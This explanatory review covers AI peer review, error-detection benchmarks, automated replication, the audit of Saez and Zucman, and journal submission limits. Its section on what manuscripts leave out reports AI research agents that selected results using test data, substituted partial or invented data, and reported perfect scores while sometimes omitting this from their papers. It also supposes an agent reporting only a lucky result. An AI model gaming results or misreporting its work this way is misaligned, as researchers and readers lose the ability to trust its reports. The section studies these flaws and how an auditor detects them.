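| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| General problems | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper. Skepthical always does so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the papers but never did, and it found only 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Looking papers up made little difference in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

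The models' results also depended on their instructions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors when given only one sentence asking for a referee report, and 37% when given the long instructions. A short list of what to check helped most models too, but in astrophysics it raised the share of complaints that were false to between 17 and 27%, compared with 3 to 6% with the long instructions. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Of those made by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

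A small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews to imitate human reviewers found fewer than 2% of the errors in either field. The model may have been too weak, but human reviews are also poor training data for finding errors if the reviewers missed most of them.

These results will soon be out of date. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation found in one model is evidence only about that model at that time.

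The rates for AI reviewers (around 70%) and the *BMJ*'s reviewers (around 30%) are not directly comparable, because the papers, fields and errors were all different. A reviewer who makes 51 comments also has more chances to hit a planted error than one who makes nine.

### People and AI on the same papers

Kim and colleagues made a more direct comparison using 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews had been published and the pre-review manuscripts were available, so three AI models could review the same versions. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists who knew the relevant fields judged whether each one was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

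On all three standards combined, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as that reviewer. The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated reviewers, but the models' correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

However, the models could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. If the highest-rated reviewers wrote as many criticisms as the others, about four per review were good (48% of 8.8), compared with about two and a half for GPT-5.2. The limit may have raised the models' percentage by making them leave out minor points. The models also had to quote evidence for every criticism, which probably helped them on the third standard.

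The study could not measure how many of a paper's errors the human or AI reviewers missed, because nobody had a complete list. Human and AI reviewers often raised different points. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as another human reviewer (26%). About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses of the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three of these caused most of the incorrect criticisms: the models lacked information about a subfield's customary methods, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor problems.

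Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers rather than replace them. That fits the evidence, but every paper in the study had eventually been accepted by a leading journal, so an AI reviewer might do better or worse on the weak manuscripts that take up much of reviewers' time.

### Why similar reviewers add little

An editor could try to catch more errors by asking several AI models to review each paper. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of the errors. The share that both miss is

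q² + r × q × (1 − q),

where r is the correlation between them. It is 0 if one reviewer's success with an error says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they find exactly the same errors. The table applies the formula to two reviewers who each find 70% of the errors. The two middle values of r come from Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics results.

| Correlation (r) | Errors both reviewers miss | Errors at least one finds |
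|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.27 (Skepthical and Claude Code) | 15% | 85% |
| 0.54 (the most similar pair in the comparison) | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

AI reviewers can complement each other if they work in different ways. On citation and numerical errors, the correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code was only about 0.04. Running the same model again is much less useful. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeats found no additional errors.

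Different models can miss the same errors. Litvak's results list eleven systems, and seven of the 100 errors escaped all of them. If the systems had missed errors independently, there would have been less than a 2% chance of even one error escaping all eleven. A twelfth system of the same kind would be unlikely to notice that the statement about excluded participants is missing, but a human reviewer who always asks about exclusions might.

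Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between AI reviewers (21%) than between human reviewers (3%), using a different measure from the one behind the 26 and 27% above. The limit of five criticisms may explain part of the difference, since reviewers who can mention only the most obvious problems are likely to choose the same ones. Even so, replacing three human reviewers with three AI models could leave an editor with fewer separate concerns to consider.

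An editor might also take agreement between the models as confirmation, the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues warned about. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose not counting AI reviewers as independent if they share an underlying model or have similar training.

More reviewers also produce more comments to check. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or 364 per paper including repeats. Together, they found 22 more planted errors than the best system alone, but made over 3,000 more comments. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their 2,960 criticisms, about 9.5 minutes each. At that pace, one person would need about 8 hours to check GPT-5.5's comments on a single paper and 58 hours to check the comments from all eleven systems. Software could merge the repeats, and many comments would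 take less time, but checking the comments would still take longer than finding possible errors.

### What a manuscript leaves out

Reviewers cannot see some flaws by reading the paper. Suppose an AI research agent tests 20 versions of a method that does not work, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 64%. If the agent reports only that version, its paper can look exactly like one from a researcher who ran a single honest test. AI reviewers can also approve fabricated papers, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite.

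In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) looked for such hidden flaws in two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. They invented a puzzle in which a program must learn a secret rule about rows of coloured shapes. The puzzle was new, so it could not have been in the systems' training data, and the researchers knew what honest results should look like.

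In one experiment, each system chose which of five candidate studies to develop or report. The choice should be based on results from the data used to develop a method, not on the final test data, which should only be used to measure how well the chosen method works. When the researchers reversed the order of the final test results and changed nothing else, the share of trials in which Agent Laboratory picked the best candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist picked the worst candidate in nearly half of its trials, because that candidate now had the highest test score.

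The systems also replaced the data they were supposed to use. An earlier version of the study, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), lists the individual runs. In some, the researchers had deliberately mislabelled 20% of the test examples, so a method that learned the true rule should have scored about 80%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in two of these runs. It had used only part of the data or made up new examples, and its papers sometimes omitted this.

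In their 2026 study, Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor equal numbers of flawed and clean projects. The auditor classified 53.7% of them correctly when it had only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% when it also had the code and a full record of the work. The record lists experiments that the paper leaves out, and the code shows which data the system actually used. In the project by Ahmad and co-authors, AI referees that ran the code had a similar advantage over those that only read the text.

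Even with the records, the auditor would raise many false alarms if flaws were uncommon. Its scores imply that, with the paper alone, it caught about a third of the flawed projects and wrongly accused about a quarter of the clean ones, and that with the records it caught roughly 79% and wrongly accused roughly 16%. If one project in ten were flawed, about 12% of its accusations would be right with the paper alone and about 36% with the records. An accusation made with the records would therefore be worth investigating but would not prove that the project was flawed.

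The auditor also had rules describing each kind of flaw, and the researchers had created some of the flaws themselves. It might miss kinds of flaws that the rules didn't describe. It also depends on the system keeping a complete and truthful record, because it couldn't detect an experiment missing from both the paper and the record.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

A benchmark's overall score depends on the mix of errors its designers chose. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, about a quarter of the errors concerned citations, and GPT-5.5 found 61% of all errors when given the long instructions. If 70% of the errors in real papers concerned citations, the same detection rates for each kind of error would give it a score of about 36%. Litvak spread the errors across many categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in published psychology.

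Planted errors may also be easier to notice. When someone changes a number in a finished paper, the rest of the text still fits the original number, so a careful reader can spot the contradiction. An author who makes a real mistake early on may carry it through every table and conclusion, leaving a paper that is consistent but wrong. Deleting information avoids this problem, and every system in Litvak's test failed on deletions. AI models also helped create the errors in both benchmarks, and they may be better at finding the kinds of mistake they can generate.

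Evidence on real errors is harder to collect because there is no complete list of them to check reviewers' findings against. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting problems in a set of randomised trials. That is lower than the roughly 30% of major errors found in the *BMJ* trial, but missing details are a different kind of problem.

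Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tried to count the mistakes in 2,500 published machine-learning papers. They told GPT-5 to look only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as incorrect formulas or numbers that contradict a table, and used a second pass to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and found at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and it also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

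Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker thought that 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published, contained at least one mistake that might affect how readers interpret or use the results. All of these papers had passed peer review, although reviewers may have noticed some small mistakes and not thought them worth mentioning.

To test the checker, the researchers examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written, and the checker found 60% of these. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, about 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes reported per paper would be real, and the true average would be about 6.5 per paper. The 83% rate comes from real reports, but only in papers that the checker had flagged for a possibly serious mistake. Applying the 60% rate to real mistakes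 assumes that they are as easy to find as planted ones. If the checker found only 30% of real mistakes, the average would be about 13.

Papers that journals later corrected or retracted would provide real errors for a better test. Researchers could give people and AI systems the original manuscripts, along with similar papers that have held up, and see who raised the right concerns. This would only work with AI systems that had not learned about the corrections during training. The test would still be limited to errors that someone eventually found.

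## Replication and laboratory capacity

No reviewer, however skilled, can tell from a paper alone whether its result would hold up. Someone has to rerun the analysis (reproduction) or repeat the study with new data (replication). Researchers seldom did either before AI began generating hypotheses, and when they did, many findings did not hold up.

### How often findings hold up

In 2015, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues reported on their repetition of 100 psychology studies. By the usual test of statistical significance, 36% replicated. The New York Times (2026) gives 39%, the share the researchers themselves judged successful. In 2016, Camerer and co-authors reported on their repetition of 18 economics experiments, and in 2018, Stodden, Seiler and Ma reported on their attempt to reproduce results from papers in *Science*.

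The largest effort so far is SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

| Project | Check | Amount checked | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | Replication | 100 studies | 36% |
| Experimental economics, 2016 | Replication | 18 experiments | 61% |
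| Cancer biology | Replication | 50 experiments | Fewer than half |
| SCORE, 2026 | Replication | 164 papers | 49% |
| *Science*, 2018 | Reproduction | 204 papers | 26% |
| SCORE, 2026 | Reproduction | 143 papers with data | 74%, at least approximately |

According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small samples do not explain the failures. The effects found in the replications were usually smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The 49% success rate depends on how success is defined, since 13 definitions gave rates from 29% to 75%.

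A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Suppose a 2009 study measured Americans' reactions to President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the choice might change the result.

The two reproduction figures in the table differ mainly because of missing data. Only the 26% includes papers whose data or code the researchers could not obtain. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) started with 600 papers, could get or rebuild the data for only 182, and assessed 143 of those. If the other 39 had reproduced at the same 74% rate, about 22% of the 600 papers would have reproduced, close to the 26% for *Science*.

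Of 1,500 papers eligible for replication in SCORE, teams started on 198 and finished 164. Resources, equipment and the number of experts willing to take part limited how many they could attempt. SCORE's researchers submitted the results in March 2025, about six years after the programme began. That is roughly 27 completed replications a year, while large publishers receive millions of manuscripts.

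Reproduction is much cheaper than replication. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association. More thorough checks need more people. In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur and 375 co-authors (2026) reran the analyses in 110 articles and tested whether the results survived reasonable changes to them, with an average of more than three researchers per article.

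### How an AI agent reproduces a paper

Most of this work happens on a computer, so an AI agent can attempt it. A typical run has four steps:

1. The agent obtains the paper and its replication package, the folder of data and code that many journals require authors to deposit.
2. It runs the code and repairs what breaks. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) lists common causes of failure, such as missing software, incompatible versions and file paths that no longer work.
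3. It saves the output and compares the numbers with the published ones. In Cui's *PaperRepro* (2026), some agents run the code and others judge the saved results.
4. It tries other specifications, meaning different reasonable ways to do the analysis. For example, it might drop some observations and see whether the conclusion changes.

Rerunning the original code also repeats any mistakes in it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) therefore gave AI agents only the data and a description of the methods, and had them write their own code. Across 48 papers that people had already reproduced, the agents recovered most of the published results. Some failures came from the agents' errors, and others from papers that described their methods too vaguely.

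Success rates vary with the task. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* tested LLMs on deliberately broken code from five studies. The LLMs fixed the code in 31 to 79% of runs, depending on the damage and on how much information they had. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), the best agent succeeded on 53% of claims and the weakest on 23%. When the agents had only the paper, all but the best almost always failed.

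### People, AI and both together

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues compared people and AI in a 2024 randomised experiment. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. In a third group, the AI-led teams, people passed the files to ChatGPT and followed its guidance without reading the paper or code.

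| Average result | People only | People with ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% is weak evidence of what AI can do today, because the models are two years old and the organisers used an ordinary chatbot instead of an autonomous agent. People using ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as people working alone, perhaps because they left part of the search to the chatbot. That drop may be more lasting than the 37%. The experiment used only 12 papers. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results, so the 94% measures how well people can rerun working code, not how much of the literature is reproducible.

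Newer models have made it possible to check whole journals. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an LLM rerun 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. Having humans do the same number of reproductions at $365 each would cost about $1.6 million. The LLM flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles (78%) or their appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

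A flagged discrepancy may be a serious error, a harmless mismatch or a mistake by the LLM. In the 2024 experiment, a team of about three people took 82 minutes to reproduce a few results, or roughly four person-hours. At that rate, one person would need about eight years to do the same for the 3,460 articles.

In the sensitivity tests, removing a single unit from the data, such as one person or country, changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. A change that large would be alarming in a paper's main result, but an article may report dozens of estimates, and one that is close to zero can double without affecting any conclusion.

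In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents chose different measures and reached noticeably different results, as human researchers also do. A single AI reanalysis that contradicts a paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper is wrong. An auditor who wanted to discredit a paper could also run many analyses and report only the unfavourable ones, which *Replication reflections* calls "negative fishing".

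Replication is harder to automate because it needs new data. Finance is an exception, since markets produce new data every day. Schwartz and colleagues cite work by Muravyev, who used an LLM to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from later years. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) suggests that agents may soon recruit people for online experiments, so a replication project that once took years might take one student a summer. That would help mainly with surveys and simple psychology experiments. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find suitable data, run a replication and interpret the outcome. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, want permanent infrastructure for automated replication.

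### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In October 2026, an anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, presented an AI audit of 138 papers by the two economists, who are known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute the problems they reported. The site lists 2,035 problems that the third agent did not refute, including 147 serious enough to change a headline number. Tyler Cowen (2026), an economist with a widely read blog, publicised the audit on October 28, shortly before the US midterm elections.

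Readers can check some of the criticisms themselves. According to the audit, a paper on a British wealth tax assumes that everyone worth over £100 million already pays income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth, but the study the paper cites assumes 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. Using the higher rate for that group would cut the tax's estimated revenue from £10 billion to about £8 billion. Other criticisms concern choices that experts disagree about, such as whether shareholders bear all of the corporate tax or workers and other investors bear part of it. Counting both kinds as "errors" makes the total hard to interpret.

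The audit also reports that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction exaggerate the paper's claim. That could indicate bias in the research, but the grading rule would raise the figure in any case. The third agent graded each error by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim, so an error that made the authors understate their claim would be less likely to count as major or moderate.

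A later test shows that the raw count of flagged issues means little. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article about the test, in which *The Economist* and the company Refine used AI models to examine 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by top economics journals. The models flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, compared with 15 per paper in the Saez and Zucman audit. A human reviewer then looked for serious errors and found a grave one in only one paper in ten. The Saez and Zucman audit reports a serious problem in 69% of its papers, but it defined and graded problems differently. A fair comparison would apply the same audit to similar papers by other economists, including opponents of wealth taxes.

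Kelkar (2026) points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that nobody can yet run that comparison, because the auditor shared no code or data. Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and replied that other researchers had scrutinised the audited work for years using public code and data. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who welcomes cheap AI replication, argued that replications must themselves be replicable and that the audit's failure to meet this standard was reason enough to ignore it. Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, expects hostile audits to produce an endless exchange of papers and rebuttals.

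Pielke's rule makes sense for the totals, which depend on thousands of hidden decisions by the agents. It is too strict for criticisms like the one about the British tax, which is right or wrong regardless of who made it. But sorting all 2,035 criticisms would take one person eight working weeks at 9.5 minutes each, the pace at which scientists judged reviewers' comments in Kim and colleagues' study. Recalculating the disputed numbers would take longer.

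AI audits can miss errors as well as overstate them. Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published economic theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped identify or correct. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), none of the models found a true error without substantial human guidance.

### What automated laboratories can speed up

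Laboratories would need to do more physical experiments to test new drugs and materials, because agents that rerun code cannot do this. Robots can help with some of these experiments. In an automated laboratory, robotic arms move samples between machines that dispense liquids, control temperature and take measurements. Software schedules the steps and records the results. Automation works best for small, standardised experiments whose results can be measured automatically, such as mixing chemicals or exposing cells to drugs.

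In cell experiments, robots increase the number of tests far more than the number of rounds of testing. Suppose an experiment takes one day of preparation and four days of growth, and robots cut the preparation to an hour without changing the growth time. A laboratory that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment could then do about 90 rounds a year instead of 73. If the robots also let it test 1,000 samples per round instead of 10, it would do over 100 times as many tests a year but have only about a quarter more chances to use the results of one round to plan the next.

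Studies of animals and patients take longer. A study of ageing in mice has to last until the mice age, and a cancer trial that measures five-year survival has to continue for at least five years after the last patient joins.

Some materials are slow to make. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid electrolytes, which carry charged atoms through a battery. Making a new one can take months. An electrical measurement then mixes the effects of the material itself, the electrodes, and the boundaries between the material's grains. Separating these effects takes practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down.

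Even a fast laboratory could not test everything that AI proposes. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and Bisht and colleagues report that independent researchers had made 736 of them, about 0.03%, by the time the work was published. At 1,000 a day, making the rest would take about six years. An outside evaluation found that the overwhelming majority of the proposed structures were not new, not practical to make or not useful, so ranking candidates better would save more laboratory time than robots could add.

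### Public money for testing

Google DeepMind describes several public investments in testing. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of automated facilities. The US government's Genesis Mission will connect the Department of Energy's laboratories with universities and AI companies. The UK has asked for ideas on automated laboratories and already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory.

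These amounts do not show how many more hypotheses laboratories will be able to test. $100 million would pay for 100,000 tests at $1,000 each, but only 2,000 at $50,000 each. Some of the money also has to go into buildings and robots first. Governments are also paying to generate more hypotheses that will need testing. Bisht and colleagues cite the Department of Energy and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency among the funders supporting autonomous AI researchers.

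Existing facilities may be the quickest source of extra capacity. Google DeepMind suggests that public laboratories rent out bench space or instrument time to researchers who want to test computational predictions. The company develops AI agents and would benefit from this, but so would scientists who already wait for equipment. But if the total time available stays the same, each slot used to test an AI hypothesis is unavailable to other projects.

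Google DeepMind gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist, its AI system for generating hypotheses, and pays for experiments that test the system's suggestions. It has also set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. Its grants fund tests that might not otherwise happen, but a company that funds tests of its own system has a reason to publicise the successes. If the company required every scientist it funds to publish every result, including failures, outsiders could calculate the success rate.

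### A register of AI-generated hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues propose something similar for all AI-generated hypotheses. An AI system would have to record its hypothesis in a central public repository before running a simulation or an automated experiment. Scientists call this preregistration, and it is already mandatory for clinical trials. Researchers in other fields often avoid it because of the extra work, but an AI system could register a hypothesis automatically with one line of code.

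A register would show how many hypotheses an AI system tested to get its reported successes. Suppose a company announces 12 discoveries by its AI system, all statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the register shows that the system tested 200 hypotheses, chance alone would produce about 10 positive results even if every hypothesis were false. If the system tested only 20, chance would produce about one.

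The failures would themselves be useful. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on failed, unpublished chemical syntheses chose conditions for new syntheses better than experienced chemists did. A register could also reveal duplicated work. When Bisht and colleagues asked ten AI models instead of one for ideas to extend materials papers, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 2.9 to 3.6. Laboratories using different models might therefore test nearly the same hypothesis without knowing it.

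Researchers could easily break the rule for simulations by running thousands in private and registering only the hypotheses that worked. The rule would be easier to enforce for physical tests, because a public facility could refuse instrument time to anyone without a registration number. Companies might object to revealing ideas before they can patent them, so the register might have to keep entries sealed for a year or two.

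Most of the work would come after registration. Someone would have to report each result and say whether a failure means the idea was wrong or the experiment went badly. Zitnik and colleagues suggest that AI could maintain a record linking each result to its hypothesis, which would save laboratories some work. Others would have to run the repository, agree on a format and check that published papers match their entries. Clemens and Mahajan (2026), in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans*, study AI tools for a similar check, but people would still have to investigate the mismatches.

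Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that agreement and compliance would be difficult, and they do not say who would run or pay for the register. The funders of public test facilities would be the natural choice, since they control access and would benefit from fewer wasted tests. They could have people check a random sample instead of every entry. Checking 200 of 10,000 entries for half an hour each would take 100 hours, and if 5% of all entries broke the rules, the checkers would find about ten.

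## Submission limits, fees and AI assistance in peer review

Governments can pay for more laboratory space, but journals and repositories depend mostly on volunteers to read papers. As submissions have risen, many journals and repositories have limited how much authors can submit, and some have begun to charge fees. Others use AI to help reviewers or to do part of the reviewing.

### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

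On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. The 40,363 submissions it received in September had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation and work out how many papers an author who uses AI can reasonably submit.

arXiv does not peer review papers, but volunteer moderators check that each one is suitable. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv also reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers.

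The cap followed a series of narrower rules. In late 2025, arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, which, as The Decoder notes, it had never officially accepted. From January 2026, new authors needed an endorsement from an existing one, and in May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-generated work. Submissions continued to grow after each change.

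Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. The two months had the same number of weekdays, so October's extra day explains little of the rise. Submissions had previously doubled in two years, or about 3% a month, so they grew at least as fast under the cap. One month of data can't rule out an effect, since submissions might have risen even more without the cap.

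The cap is also easy to get around. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), the cap counts rejected papers but not papers that a co-author submits. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A team of five could post ten papers a month this way.

Even if nobody evaded the cap, it might barely reduce total submissions. If 1,000 people had each been submitting four papers a month, limiting them to two would remove 2,000 papers, or 5% of September's submissions. That could still help moderators if those papers took unusually long to check. Other authors' waiting time would therefore be a better measure of the cap's success than the number of submissions.

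### Limits at conferences, journals and funders

*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several journals that have introduced submission limits, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* gives the limits at two AI conferences.

| Organisation | Limit for each author |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 (conference) | 20 papers, with a stricter rule for some new authors |
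| CVPR 2027 (conference) | 25 papers |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | 3 papers a year from January 2027, with at most 2 desk rejections |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions in any 24 months |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | An annual quota since July 2026, with a formula for shared papers |

The conference caps affect very few authors. ICLR reports that under 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to its previous conference. Its rule for new authors applies to more people. Someone who has never published at a major venue may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors.

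*Change the Funnel* simulated that rule and found that it blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. The newest authors led 76% of the blocked papers, although they made up about 29% of all authors and were just as able as the others in the simulation. The blocked papers were about as good as those the rule let through. *Change the Funnel* argues for a different solution, so its authors had a reason to look for faults in the limits. Even so, a rule based on past publications will clearly affect people who have none the most.

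The simulation also included a cap of two papers per lead author, which is much stricter than any conference's. This cap reduced reviewing hours by 24%, and the papers that authors held back were worse on average than those they submitted. But about 6% of the best papers never reached reviewers, because some prolific authors had written more than two good ones. Productive researchers can fairly object that such a cap excludes their third-best paper without review, however good it is.

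Zhong (2026), in *Position*, doubts that submission caps that apply to every listed author would stop many papers. At ICLR 2025, one person was listed on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than seven. A person over the limit could take their name off the less important papers, and their colleagues would still submit those papers. Zhong has no direct evidence that authors would do this.

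If a paper counts against every author's limit, a professor allowed three submissions a year may not want to use one on a student's project. Lawford notes that counting a paper in full against each co-author could discourage collaboration, and that counting it only against the submitter lets team members take turns submitting. Some proposals therefore divide the count between co-authors or make it depend on their roles.

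Funders have limited grant applications for similar reasons. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher. It said that few researchers sent more than six on average, but that AI tools had enabled some to submit over 40 in one round. The limit therefore prevents extreme cases but does little to reduce reviewers' usual workload. The UK Medical Research Council has returned to interviewing applicants. An interview can show whether applicants understand their own proposals, which good writing no longer does, but interviewing everyone would take a panel far longer than interviewing a shortlist.

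### Quotas compared with fees

A journal could also reduce submissions by charging for them. Lawford asks whether a quota or a fee gives reviewers better papers when both result in the same amount of reviewing work. In the model, each author has several finished manuscripts and knows which are better. Authors submit their best manuscripts up to the limit under a quota, whereas under a fee they submit every manuscript that seems worth the money.

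Suppose each author has 10 manuscripts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the journal can review an average of two per author. Lawford's formulas give these results:

| Rule | Papers submitted per author | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 0.50 |
| Quota of two | 2 | 0.86 |
| Fee that deters everyone equally | 2 on average | 0.90 |
| Fee that deters half of the authors more | 3.5 for one half, 0.5 for the other | 0.84 |

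A fee that deters everyone equally does better than the quota because an author with four excellent manuscripts can submit all of them and an author with none can submit nothing. In the last row, however, half the authors submit everything above 0.65 while the others submit only manuscripts above 0.95. Reviewers then see many middling papers from the first group and miss good ones from the second.

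With M manuscripts per author and a quota of K, the quota gives reviewers papers that are at least as good on average if

σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1)).

Here σ² is the variance of the authors' cut-offs, which measure how selective the fee makes each author. The covariance γ measures whether authors with better work overall have higher cut-offs. In the example, the authors' work is equally good overall, so γ is zero. The quota does better in the last row because the variance there, 0.0225, is greater than the right-hand side, which is about 0.015. If the fee mainly deterred authors with weaker work, γ would be negative and the fee would compare better with the quota.

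Fees become less fair as AI increases the number of manuscripts, because the journal must keep raising the fee to hold reviewers' workload constant. Suppose a fifth of authors are well funded and the fee weighs 1.5 times as heavily on everyone else. Once each author has 30 manuscripts, a fee that holds submissions to an average of two per author shuts out everyone except the well-funded fifth, who submit ten papers each. The average quality is then 0.83, compared with 0.95 under a quota. Lawford points out that this complete exclusion depends on paper quality having an upper limit. Without one, poorly funded authors would still submit an occasional exceptional paper.

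The argument for quotas relies on authors being able to rank their own papers. They seem to do this better than they judge their chances of acceptance. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the typical author expected a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 25%. At another conference, ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but these results suggest that overconfident authors can still choose sensibly between two of their manuscripts.

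A quota does not limit the number of authors, so total submissions can keep growing as more people submit. Authors can also send their remaining papers to journals without quotas. *California Management Review* already had caps when it introduced a fee in September 2026, and said the caps had proved insufficient. Lawford suggests that the two could work together, with the fee discouraging weak submissions and the quota preventing anyone from flooding the journal. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, whose work Lawford cites, derive the fee and reviewing capacity that a journal should choose as AI increases submissions.

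### Where a fee sends papers

The economist Joshua Gans summarises an argument by Scott Cunningham that AI will let everyone write more papers while journals publish the same number. Cunningham expects journals to struggle to tell the papers apart and therefore to raise fees to hold submissions down.

In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals (22.6%) charged a submission fee in July 2026. The share was 68% among the top 50 journals and 2% among the bottom 50, and the median fee was $143. In a companion paper on journal certification, Fourie estimates that posted fees are only about 1% of what an acceptance is worth to an author, far too low to limit submissions to the number reviewers have time for.

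Fourie's model shows why a higher fee might help one journal without helping reviewers overall. A rejected author can try the next journal, so getting into the better one gains the author only the difference in value between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication is worth $12,000 in the first journal and $8,000 in the second. With a 10% chance of acceptance, trying the first is worth $400, or $200 if waiting for its decision costs the author $200. The author would still try the first journal if the fee were $143, but would go straight to the second if it were $250.

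Reviewers save time if the author skips that first submission and changes nothing else, but not if the author submits to a similar journal that charges no fee instead. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces the total demand for reviews only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports.

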